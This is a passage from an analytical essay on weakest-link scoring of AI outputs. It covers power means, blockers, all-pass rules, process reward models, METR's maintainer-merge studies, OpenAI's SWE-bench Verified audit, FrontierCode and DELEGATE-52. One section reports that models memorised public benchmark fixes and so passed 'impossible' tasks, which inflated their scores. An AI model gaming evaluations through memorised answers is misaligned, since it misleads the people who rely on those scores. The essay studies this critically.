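| Power mean, q = −1 | ((s₁^q + … + sₙ^q) / n)^(1/q) | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Power mean, q = −5 | the same | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Mean of the worst 40% | mean of the two lowest s | 0.575 | 0.80 |
| Translation error points | 100 × (1 − points / words) | 97.1 | 97.5 |
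| Mean with a blocker | mean, or 0 if the contract section is below 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 |
| All-pass | 1 if every s is at least 0.75, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |

The minimum is the purest *weakest-link score*, a score that depends only, or almost only, on the worst unit. It ignores the other units, so Memo A would still get 0.20 if its other four sections were just as bad. It is also sensitive to grading noise. If a grader's marks for sections of Memo B's quality average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest of five marks will average about 0.74 and the lowest of 60 about 0.68, so a long memo would look worse than a short one of the same quality.

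The product extends the formula for flawless outputs to units with different chances of being right. Multiplying makes sense if a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the section contains no fatal defect, but not if it means "competent but thin". A memo with 60 competent but thin sections would score less than two in a million, though it might be usable. Taking the *n*th root of the product gives the geometric mean, which removes the penalty for length but, like perplexity, lets many good sections dilute a bad one.

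A *power mean* lets the evaluator choose how much the worst unit counts. It equals the ordinary mean when the exponent *q* is 1 and approaches the minimum as *q* becomes more negative. When *q* is negative, a single zero makes the whole score zero. If no unit scores zero, adding good units still dilutes the effect of a bad one, but slowly. A 60-section memo with one section at 0.2 and the rest at 0.95 would have an ordinary mean of 0.94, but a power mean of 0.45 with *q* at −5.

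Averaging only the worst few percent of units is less sensitive to noise than taking the minimum. The table uses 40% because 5% of five sections is less than one section. In a 60-claim memo, the worst 5% would be three claims, but in a 600-claim report it would be 30, so the wrong date would be averaged with 29 other claims. An evaluator looking for a single fatal defect would do better to average a fixed number of units than a fixed percentage. The same choice arises when scoring images by region.

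Translators who use the MQM framework deduct points for errors instead of scoring sections, usually one for a minor error, five for a major one and 25 for a critical one. If Memo A has one critical error and four minor ones in 1,000 words, and Memo B has five major ones in the same length, they score 97.1 and 97.5, so the severity weights alone hardly distinguish them. In a 10,000-word document, a critical error would lower the score by only a quarter of a point. Under the rule that any critical error fails the text, only Memo B can pass.

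A *blocker* works the same way for criteria that the designers choose in advance. Failing a blocker sets the whole score to zero. FrontierCode, a coding benchmark from Cognition, uses blockers alongside ordinary criteria. A blocker works only if designers anticipate the fatal defect. If they had made the finance section the blocker, Memo A would have kept its 0.80.

All-pass scoring, which Harvey uses for its legal benchmark, treats every criterion as a blocker. The result depends heavily on the passing threshold the designers set for each one. If the threshold were 0.9 instead of 0.75, both memos would fail.

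Memo B does better on most of these scores, and it is the right choice for a board that will use the memo as delivered. But none of the scores accounts for repair. Correcting a single digit would make Memo A the better memo, whereas improving Memo B would mean rewriting every section.

### Scoring the steps of a solution

The best evidence on how these formulas compare in practice comes from mathematics. A *process reward model* is an AI model that scores each step of a worked solution. Researchers often use one to choose among several attempts at the same problem, a method called best-of-N, so they need to combine each attempt's step scores into a single number. *VersaPRM* (2025) describes using the lowest, last or mean step score. Many researchers multiply the scores instead.

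Choosing between the minimum and the product of the step scores seems to matter little, since one very low score makes both low. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Lightman and colleagues that the choice makes little difference, and compares the product with the last step's score. When its reward model chose among eight attempts, these two rules gave nearly the same average accuracy for three small language models: 40.6% and 40.7% for one, 23.7% and 24.7% for another, and 42.1% under both for the third.

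Larger differences appear when the step scores mean different things. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models from the Qwen team and others. When the models had learned from people or AI judges who marked each step as right or wrong, the minimum and the product chose better solutions than the last step's score did. The last step's score worked better for models trained on *Monte Carlo estimates*, in which a language model finishes the solution several times from a given step and the researchers record how often it reaches the correct answer.

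A Monte Carlo score is a forecast of the final result, so each step's score already includes the risk from every later step. If the forecast stays at 80% through five steps, the chance of a correct answer is 80%, but multiplying the five scores gives 33%. Memo B's low product came from the same kind of misreading.

These comparisons have a serious limitation, because best-of-N counts an attempt as successful if its final answer is right, even if the reasoning is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that this can reverse the ranking of reward models. A model trained on human labels led to the correct answer 64.9% of the time, compared with 65.9% for one trained on Monte Carlo estimates. On a separate test of finding the first wrong step, where the score combines accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions, the model trained on human labels scored 56.5 and the Monte Carlo model 40.1. Four publicly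 available reward models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. For those solutions, using the lowest step score effectively meant scoring only the final answer. The best rule for choosing answers may therefore be a poor one for finding defects.

Other studies of best-of-N favour less extreme rules. *Grounding the Score* (2026) compared five rules on problems with pictures and found that the geometric mean was best or nearly best for choosing among eight attempts. *SCAN* (2025) describes a voting method that adds the minimum scores of all attempts with the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. This method beat choosing the single attempt with the highest minimum. Such voting works when attempts end in a short answer that software can compare, so it could help with the contract's end date but not with a whole memo.

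Weakest-link scores are harder to use in training. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to train a reward model to find the wrong step in a solution, using data that showed only whether the final answer was right. The model estimated the probability of an error at each stage, and, following weakest-link logic, they used the highest of these as the estimate for the whole solution. The training failed. The model made useful predictions only for the complete solution and gave the same trivial value to every earlier stage, because it could do well in training by using only the end of the solution.

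They replaced the maximum with a weighted sum in which likelier errors get more weight:

error score = Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σ exp(pⱼ/α).

Here *p*ₜ is the estimated probability of an error by step *t*, and α controls how close the result is to the maximum. Memo A has error scores of 0.05 for four sections and 0.8 for the fifth. The formula gives 0.31 when α is 1 and 0.74 when α is 0.2, compared with a mean of 0.20 and a maximum of 0.80.

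With α at 1, the larger of Jia and colleagues' two reward models scored 40.2 on finding the first wrong step, against 38.1 for the next best method that learned without human step labels. The scores for the smaller model were 37.6 and 30.9. The best value of α varied with the data and the model. In a separate experiment, 0.2 worked best and nearly matched training on step-by-step labels. Jia and colleagues explain that a large α spreads blame onto correct steps, while a very small one lets the model learn from only one wrong step at a time.

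### A consulting benchmark with a gate

Deccan AI, which sells evaluation data to AI developers, has published a benchmark that reports both gradual and strict scores for the same work. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) gave 70 management consulting tasks to three research agents, all of which now have successors. The source documents contained deliberate traps, such as inconsistent units or a footnote that contradicted the main text.

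Each task came with specific pass-or-fail checks, 14.9 on average. A former consultant also scored every response from 0 to 3 on five criteria: data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance, execution and format. If *V* is the percentage of checks passed, *r* is an expert score and r̄ is the mean of the five, then

relaxed score = 0.5 × V + 0.5 × (r̄ / 3) × 100,

strict score = relaxed score if min r > 0, otherwise 0.

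The benchmark accepts a response only if min *r* > 0, r̄ ≥ 2.5 and *V* ≥ 80%.

| | o3-deep-research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks passed | 60.2% | 58.2% | 48.6% |
| Mean expert score (0–3) | 1.89 | 1.68 | 1.55 |
| Responses with at least one zero | 10.0% | 30.0% | 41.4% |
| Relaxed score | 61.5 | 57.2 | 50.2 |
| Strict score | 61.4 | 52.6 | 38.5 |
| Responses accepted | 15.7% | 12.9% | 12.9% |

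The strict scores span nearly 23 points, while the acceptance rates span fewer than three. Even so, the only statistically significant difference in strict scores was between o3 and Claude.

The gap between o3 and Claude is 11.3 points on the relaxed score and 22.9 on the strict one, so about half of the strict gap comes from the gate. All 35 of o3's zeros came from seven responses, so each must have scored zero on all five criteria. Asthana and colleagues describe o3's failures as proportional rather than catastrophic because the zeros were spread evenly over the criteria, but seven responses that fail every criterion would produce that same even spread. The gate barely lowered o3's score because those responses had earned almost no credit to begin with. Claude's 62 zeros were spread over 29 responses, about two in each, and many of those responses had earned credit on other criteria. The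 gate therefore penalised Claude most, for the kind of failure it is meant to catch.

The same condition has no effect in the acceptance rule. Asthana and colleagues report that it never rejected a response that the other two conditions would have accepted, and they keep it as a safeguard for future cases. But it can never reject such a response, because a response with one zero can score at most 12 of 15 points, a mean of 2.4, and the rule already requires a mean of 2.5.

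Some fatal defects could still get past the acceptance rule. A response can fail three of 15 checks and still reach the 80% threshold. It can also score 1 out of 3 for data integrity and still pass if it gets full marks on everything else. In one task, a single miscalculated revenue figure would lead a packaging company to commit about €4.5 billion to investments on a faulty basis. If only one check covered that figure, a response that got it wrong could still pass 93% of its checks. An expert might notice the error and mark the response down, but a blocker on that figure would reject it more reliably.

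The acceptance rates could be close because the agents are equally good at producing usable work or because the test is too small to show a difference. The benchmark accepted 11 responses from o3 (15.7%) and nine from each of the others (12.9%). The 95% confidence interval for o3 runs from 7.1% to 24.3%, and if 15.7% and 12.9% were the true rates, reliably distinguishing them would take more than 2,000 tasks. One expert graded each response and a second reviewed the grades, but nobody measured how often two experts would independently agree. That matters near the threshold, where one point can decide whether the benchmark accepts a response.

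None of the three agents produced an acceptable response on 45 of the 70 tasks, one did on 21, and two did on four. Only one task had acceptable responses from both o3 and Claude. A client who ran all three agents and could recognise an acceptable response would have had one for 25 tasks, or 36%.

### Problems with strict scoring

One objection to all-pass scoring is that the pass rate depends on how finely the designers divide the criteria. For example, one criterion might require a memo to state the contract's end date, notice period and renewal terms. Splitting it into three shouldn't change a perfect grader's verdict, since the memo needs all three facts either way. But a real grader may overlook a missing notice period when it is part of a longer criterion, yet fail the memo when the notice period has its own criterion. Each added criterion also gives the grader another chance to make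 a mistake.

The effect is much larger if the new criteria add requirements. If a system meets each independent criterion 99% of the time, tripling the number of criteria from 60 to 180 cuts its pass rate from 55% to 16%. An average avoids this drop, but splitting the contract criterion triples its weight in the average.

All-pass rates from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare. Asthana and colleagues compare results from their consulting benchmark with those from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional work with about four criteria per task. The best agent on APEX-Agents met every criterion on 24.0% of tasks, while the best all-pass rate on the consulting benchmark was 14.3%. Yet the best average score was higher on the consulting benchmark, at 60.2% against 53.9%. Much of the gap in all-pass rates is probably because the consulting benchmark has more checks.

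Designers can reduce the problem by separating blockers from preferences. A criterion is a blocker if a user would refuse the work for failing it alone. If only 12 of the 60 criteria are blockers, splitting one of the other 48 doesn't change the pass rate. Designers may disagree about which criteria are blockers, but under all-pass scoring every criterion is already one.

Grading mistakes are a more serious problem. If a grader wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that an output has met, a perfect output's average score falls only to 99%, but just 55% of perfect 60-criterion outputs pass. For 95% of them to pass, the grader could make only about one error in 1,170 criteria, the same limit as for the memo system. With 12 blockers instead of 60 criteria, 89% of perfect outputs would pass at a 1% error rate.

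Using several judges helps only if the evaluator combines their verdicts in the right way. Suppose each judge wrongly fails 1% of criteria, independently of the others. If two judges grade every output and the evaluator averages their pass rates, as Vals AI does for the legal benchmark, the expected pass rate for perfect outputs is still 55%. Requiring both judges to approve every criterion lowers it to 30%, while using three judges and a majority vote on each criterion raises it to 98%. But AI judges often make the same mistakes. If all three make half of their mistakes on the same criteria, the majority vote passes only about 74% of perfect outputs.

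A vote can't correct a bad criterion, because careful judges will all apply it. Evaluators can find impossible criteria, like the 17 that Harvey removed, by examining those that every strong system fails. They also need to look for defects that no criterion covers. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes a memo that makes a correct legal claim and cites a real case, but the cited passage doesn't support the claim. Thomson Reuters, where Alexander works, scores each output automatically and also has lawyers judge whether the output as a whole is fit for professional use. The company was evaluating its own product, so its results are weak evidence about quality, but the example shows why a checklist may not be enough.

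Another objection to all-pass scoring is that pass rates near zero carry little information. In a test of 100 outputs, a system with a true pass rate of 0.1% has a 90% chance of scoring zero, and one with a pass rate five times as high has a 61% chance. The same problem affects training, because many methods have a model attempt a task several times and reinforce the attempts that score best. If the model succeeds 1% of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight fail in 92% of cases. They then get the same score, even if some came closer to passing than others.

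Partial credit supplies a training signal, but a plain average can make the signal from a fatal defect very weak. Veličković and colleagues prove that when a model copies a long string with one wrong digit, the training signal for correcting that digit shrinks towards zero as the string gets longer. It may be better to give partial credit but weight it towards the parts that matter most. Fang and colleagues did something like this by giving more weight in training to tokens that depended on distant context. In one experiment, accuracy on a retrieval task rose to 46%, compared with 24% under ordinary training. With different training data, the gain was two percentage points or less.

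For evaluation, the simplest approach is to report the average and the pass rate, along with the number of criteria and an estimate of the grader's error rate. A developer can use the average to see progress before many outputs pass, and a buyer can use the pass rate to see how many outputs would need more work. Evaluators could also count near misses. In the consulting benchmark, 59 of the 210 responses passed at least 80% of their checks. Twelve of those scored below 2 on exactly one of the five expert criteria, which was execution for five responses, data integrity for four and format for three.

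## Code that passes its tests but cannot be merged

Programmers can check part of their work automatically with *tests*, short programs that run a piece of code on a known input and compare the result with the right answer. Most shared software projects also have *maintainers*, developers who review each proposed change and decide whether to *merge* it into the main copy of the code. A change can pass every test and still be rejected, because tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

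Suppose an online shop asks an AI agent to make a function return prices in pence instead of pounds. Twelve other places in the program, known as call sites, use the function, and the agent updates eleven of them. The twelfth calculates refunds, and no test covers it. All the tests pass, but if the change were merged, the shop would refund customers a hundred times what they paid. A maintainer who spots the missed call site can't merge the rest of the change without fixing it, so the whole change goes back to its author, even though the repair may be a single line.

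A security hole is often a single defect in otherwise good code. If eleven pages of a website check that a visitor has permission to see the data and the twelfth does not, an attacker can get the data through the twelfth. Ordinary tests rarely reveal the hole because they mostly check that the program works for legitimate users.

Maintainers also reject working code if it would make the program harder for them to change safely later. Code that duplicates an existing function, lacks documentation or comes without its own tests has this effect.

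### Fifteen changes, none ready to merge

METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, compares the two kinds of judgement on the same work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, took 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each task. METR gave the tasks to a simple agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then checked its code with hidden tests the developers had written for their own versions. The agent passed 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

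METR's staff then read one change for each of 15 tasks and marked each of five kinds of problem as present or absent. They counted a change as mergeable only if it had none of these problems, and no change qualified. The table shows the share of changes with each problem.

| Problem | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
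| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests gave a lot of information about the first row and almost none about the others. Even in the first row, the tests missed a fault in the core function of one of the four changes that passed.

Each of the 15 changes had at least three of the five problems, and the four that passed the tests had 13 problems in total, so these were not good changes ruined by a single defect. An average over the five categories would have revealed that something was wrong. The study is better evidence that tests miss much of what maintainers want than that one fault typically stops a merge.

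Four changes is also a very small sample. Even if maintainers would accept half of the changes that pass the tests, a sample of four would contain no acceptable ones about 6% of the time. And the reviewers worked for METR, not for the projects.

METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of the 15 changes mergeable, and 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The second figure is about a third of the time the original developers took to do the whole task. METR calls these estimates very rough, but they show that the number of problems is a poor predictor of repair time. In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji. Its version worked, but it ignored an existing function that did part of the job, and it had problems in all four of the other categories. METR estimated that the repair would take 15 minutes. In another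 task, the agent added support for a new kind of type in Python but overlooked users who had registered their own rule for such a type. That change had only three problems, one of them in its core function, but METR estimated 20 minutes for the repair.

### Maintainers judge without knowing the author

In March 2026 METR published a larger study with real maintainers. It used problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that was for a time the standard test of coding agents. Each problem comes from an issue, meaning a bug report or a request, that developers of an open-source Python project had already resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. Its change must pass hidden tests, some of which fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Others pass both before and after the fix, to check that nothing else broke. This is all-pass scoring, but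 it covers only behaviour that the original developers wrote tests for.

Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, mixed with 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each change. For each one, the maintainers said whether they would merge it and, if not, why.

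The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. Merge decisions are a noisy measurement because projects' standards shift and careful reviewers can disagree about style. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% merge rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates were 24 points lower than the automated test scores, compared with 35 points lower before it.

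Together, the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of problems, and that maintainers would have merged a change on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR itself says that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass.

The adjustment may be inaccurate. It assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a sound AI change as a sound human one. It is also based on 47 changes, so the true acceptance rate for human work could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. The gap would be about 16 points at the low end of that range and 30 at the high end, so the gap is real, but its size is uncertain. Some maintainers may also have recognised the human changes, since their projects had merged them, which would make 68% too high and the adjustment too small.

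METR sorted the rejections into three main groups: the change didn't fix the issue or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for instance because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Only some of these are fatal defects like the one in the refund calculation. The mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests despite faults in their core function. With Claude Opus 4, many problems went from failing the tests to failing only on quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was clearly weaker than the Anthropic models on quality.

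How capable a model appears depends heavily on who or what judges its code. METR often describes a model by the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on these problems, that length was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. These estimates are unstable because most of the problems are short, but the length is almost certainly greater when judged by the tests.

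METR does not interpret these results as a limit on what AI can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can revise a change after review and resubmit it. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about quality and conventions. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and several generations have followed it. However, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient than a real one.

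Even with those limits, a model that passes the tests on 60% of problems has produced mergeable work for fewer than 60% of them. A buyer who assumes the two rates are equal will budget too little time for review and repair.

### Why developers gave up on SWE-bench Verified

Tests can also reject code that works. METR assumed this rarely happened. When maintainers reviewed some changes that had failed the tests, they found a valid change for only one of 27 issues. A sample that small is compatible with a true rate of nearly one in five.

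OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a larger audit, covering 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems that OpenAI's o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the 138 had flaws in the tests or description serious enough to make the problem extremely difficult or impossible for anyone to solve.

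Most often, the tests required a detail that the task description left out. One issue was a request for a code-analysis tool to take account of type hints in Python programs. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails before the tests start. In other problems, the tests covered work beyond the instructions. One came from a human change that fixed three separate issues in a mathematics library. The agent's instructions described only one of them, but the tests checked all three.

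OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to prevent this. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an older collection, and OpenAI kept 500. The research group Epoch AI once estimated that 5% to 10% of those still contained errors, and its page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed". OpenAI's audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are flawed, even if every problem outside the audit is sound. If all 82 were impossible, a model with no inside knowledge could score at most 84%, and the best reported score by then was 80.9%.

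Models did have inside knowledge, though, because the problems and their solutions are public and developers train models on public code. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged nearly impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the issue did not, along with the software version that introduced it.

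So flawed tests lowered scores and memorization raised them, by amounts that varied between models. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark in February 2026. Memorization is also a problem for METR's study, because a model that remembers the human fix may write something close to what the maintainers merged. If that happened often, the gap on unfamiliar code would be wider than 24 points.

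OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and then withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken too. Some of the flaws are familiar, but the one engineers cited most often was weak tests, which let an incomplete fix pass, such as one that misses a call site. Engineers cited weak tests in 9.4% of all tasks, while a review led by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%.

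By then, the leading score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It could have done so through lucky guesses, memory or weak tests, and the score does not show which.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail with audit results, hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. An audit trail would not have fixed SWE-bench Verified, but readers would have learned sooner how far to trust an 80% score.

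### How FrontierCode scores a change

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, built a benchmark to test whether maintainers would merge a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes its 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and set the criteria a change must meet to be merged.

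The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. Blockers cover faults that would stop a merge, such as wrong behaviour, poor performance or edits to unrelated files. Non-blockers cover qualities like readability that would not usually stop one. A change scores zero if it fails any blocker; otherwise it passes, and its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. The average score therefore cannot exceed the pass rate.

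Grading begins with ordinary tests of what the code does, followed by commands that build the program and run the project's style checks. The remaining methods are meant to capture what ordinary tests miss.

One check covers the tests that the agent wrote. The grader runs them on the old code, where they must fail, because a test that passes on broken code can't detect the fault. This is an easy way to catch empty tests, but it doesn't prove that a test is good, since a test can also fail just because it calls a function that the old code didn't have.

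Another checks the scope of the change. The maintainer can list files the agent is allowed or forbidden to change, limit the number of changed lines, and have a language model check that an edit stays inside a particular function.

Cognition tries to avoid the `get_annotation` problem by using a language model to adapt the tests to each solution. If the agent's function name or error message wording differs from the one in the tests, the model edits the tests, or sometimes the program, to make them match before the tests run. This accepts more correct solutions, but it adds a risk that the model will hide a difference that mattered.

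Finally, a language model reviews the code for qualities that no test can measure. Each task's creator looks for gaps in the criteria by trying to pass with a deliberately wrong solution, as a lazy programmer might, and then writes a valid but unusual solution to see whether the grading wrongly rejects it.

### A warning message on two streams

Lu and colleagues illustrate the method with a C++ tool that prints warnings from many places in its code. The task is to create one function, `LOG_WARNING`, that adds the prefix "warning:" and always prints to standard error, and to use it for every warning in the program.

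When a warning spans several lines, the maintainer wants a single call to `LOG_WARNING` with all the lines chained to it. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line only and sent the remaining lines directly to the error stream. A user would see the same text either way, but the maintainer had required the chained form for merging, so the change scored zero.

The objection to Opus's version is that it could cause a bug later. If the maintainers edited `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the first line of each long warning would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen. Nobody editing the function would have a reason to expect this, and no test of the current behaviour could reveal it.

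The task was to put all warnings under the control of one function, and in Opus's version some of the text is outside that function's control, so a maintainer would have good reason to send the change back. The flaw would be minor if the change were only meant to print warnings correctly. The score of zero is harder to defend than the rejection, because a change that doesn't compile also gets zero, and this one needs only a few minutes of editing.

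Testing for unstated requirements can also be unfair. OpenAI counts it as a flaw when hidden tests enforce a requirement that the instructions omit and that nobody could reasonably infer. FrontierCode omits requirements on purpose, with task descriptions about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, so the agent has to infer them from the surrounding code. The two positions are compatible, but whether a task is fair then depends on what counts as reasonable to infer. Here the agent had a fairly good clue. The instructions asked it to bring all warning logs into one function, and a person who took that literally would not leave half of a message outside.

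### Scores from June to October

In June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Those figures imply about 87% on the easiest 50 tasks and 55% on the middle 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest 50 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%. Cognition picked those 50 for their difficulty, so the low headline scores are less informative about everyday coding than they appear.

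Lu and colleagues also advertise an 81% improvement in accuracy, but they describe it in two different ways. In one place, they say FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, meaning that it passes fewer wrong solutions. In another, they say it makes 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks". Those errors would also include correct solutions that the benchmark rejects. The two measures can differ because a stricter benchmark can have fewer false positives but reject more correct solutions. The false positive rate matters most to a reader worried about fatal defects, but the 81% figure is hard to use until Cognition clarifies which of the two it measured.

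Version 1.1 dealt with agents that look up the answer. It allows ordinary internet use but gives zero to any attempt that consults a source containing the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) followed in October. It draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers. The reference solutions, which show one correct way to do each task, change 67% more files and 89% more lines than in version 1.1. It also puts more emphasis on thoroughness. One kind of criterion checks whether an agent told about a bug in one part of the program also finds and fixes the same bug in a neighbouring part, much like the shop's missed call site.

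The new version includes security patches, where small details often determine whether an attack works. While checking the tasks, one of Cognition's AI agents found a vulnerability that human reviewers had missed in one of the open-source projects' own code, and the company reported it to the project's maintainers. In 80% of tasks, the reference solution differs from the code that the project originally adopted, partly because checking repeatedly revealed cases that the original code did not handle. FrontierCode's standard for merging is thus stricter than the one that projects apply in practice. Lu and colleagues offer no human baseline like the 68% acceptance rate with which METR could compare its models.

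Cognition published these scores with the release, giving each model at its best setting:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
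| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |

Part of the drop comes from having more blockers. A rough estimate treats each score as a pass rate and the blockers as independent and equally hard. Under those assumptions, 43% more blockers would lower Opus 5.5's score from 54.6% to about 42%, a little below its actual score, and Kimi K3's from 44.2% to about 31%, far above its actual 17.7%. The extra blockers could therefore explain the whole drop for the two leading models, but for the others the new tasks also seem to have been harder in themselves.

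Cognition promoted its own model, SWE-2, in September by citing its 50.0% on version 1.1, within a point of a leading Anthropic model at a much lower cost (*Introducing SWE-2*, 2026). Seven weeks later, SWE-2 fell from third to sixth of the eight models on the company's new test. The table gives little evidence that Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to the old version, because Kimi K3, which Cognition trained further to make SWE-2, lost just as many points. Publishing the result counts in Cognition's favour, although the company still chooses the tasks, the graders and the blockers.

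Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models cannot learn the answers in training, as they did with SWE-bench Verified. This also prevents outsiders from inspecting the blockers and judging how many resemble the refund calculation and how many resemble `LOG_WARNING`. Artificial Analysis publishes a second set of scores in its *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, using its own implementation of version 2.0 with 132 tasks and three attempts at each.

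## Reports, filings and edited documents

Nobody can run tests on a report as developers do on a program. Readers could once judge a report's reliability partly by its style, because people who write carelessly often check facts carelessly too. A language model writes just as smoothly when it gets a figure wrong, so good prose is now weak evidence that anyone checked the facts.

Errors in documents also spread, because people write documents from other documents. An analyst copies the wrong contract date from the deal memo into a valuation, the finance director copies the valuation into a budget, and a bank lends against the budget. Comparing the budget with the valuation won't reveal the error, because both repeat it. By then, correcting the memo would still leave the error in the valuation and the budget, and the bank has already made the loan.

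### Measuring damage by undoing each edit

People often use AI to edit existing documents, and the model can damage text that nobody asked it to change. Finding that damage by hand takes a lot of work. Harvey's experts, for instance, wrote more than 75,000 criteria for their legal benchmark. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measure this damage without a marking scheme or a reference answer. Every edit in their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, comes with a second edit that reverses it.

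One of the test documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. The researchers first tell the model to split the ledger into separate files, one for each expense category. In a fresh session, they give it those files and tell it to merge them back into a single ledger in date order. A perfect editor would reproduce the original, so any difference in content is damage. The researchers then start another round trip from the damaged ledger, with a different edit, and continue for ten round trips, or 20 interactions.

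The benchmark has 310 sets of documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation. Each set contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and five to ten pairs of edits. It also contains *distractors*, 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the model does not need.

To compare the final document with the original, Laban and colleagues wrote a program for each field to break documents into parts. For a recipe, ingredients and steps each make up 40% of the score, and tips make up 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, while changing it to 0.2 kg does not affect it.

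They also tested whether a general-purpose measure could do the same job. The best alternative was an AI judge, GPT 5.4, but its scores correlated at only 0.47 with those of the specialised programs on about 4,600 pairs of documents of similar length. AI judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the documents still looked much like the originals. Measures that compare the overall meaning of two texts had the same bias, and human readers have a similar problem with fluent text.

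The method cannot show which half of a round trip caused the damage. A model that carries out only part of an edit also has less to undo, and an AI judge classified about 17% of the steps as partial attempts, so the scores may be somewhat too high. All the edits have to be reversible, which rules out common requests such as shortening a report or improving its style.

### A few large losses

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. After 20 interactions, the similarity score had fallen by half on average, and by about 25% for the three best models of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4.

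An average like that could come from many small errors or from occasional large ones. To find out which, the researchers looked for *critical failures*, which they define as round trips that lower the score by at least ten points. The last column of the table shows the estimated loss excluding critical failures, calculated by applying the published percentages to each model's total loss.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Runs with a critical failure | Share of loss from critical failures | Points lost to smaller errors |
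|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38.1% | 86.3% | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 49.7% | 86.1% | 3.7 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.2% | 80.9% | 5.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 61.3% | 87.2% | 4.6 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 71.5% | 92.9% | 3.7 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96.4% | 95.7% | 3.7 |

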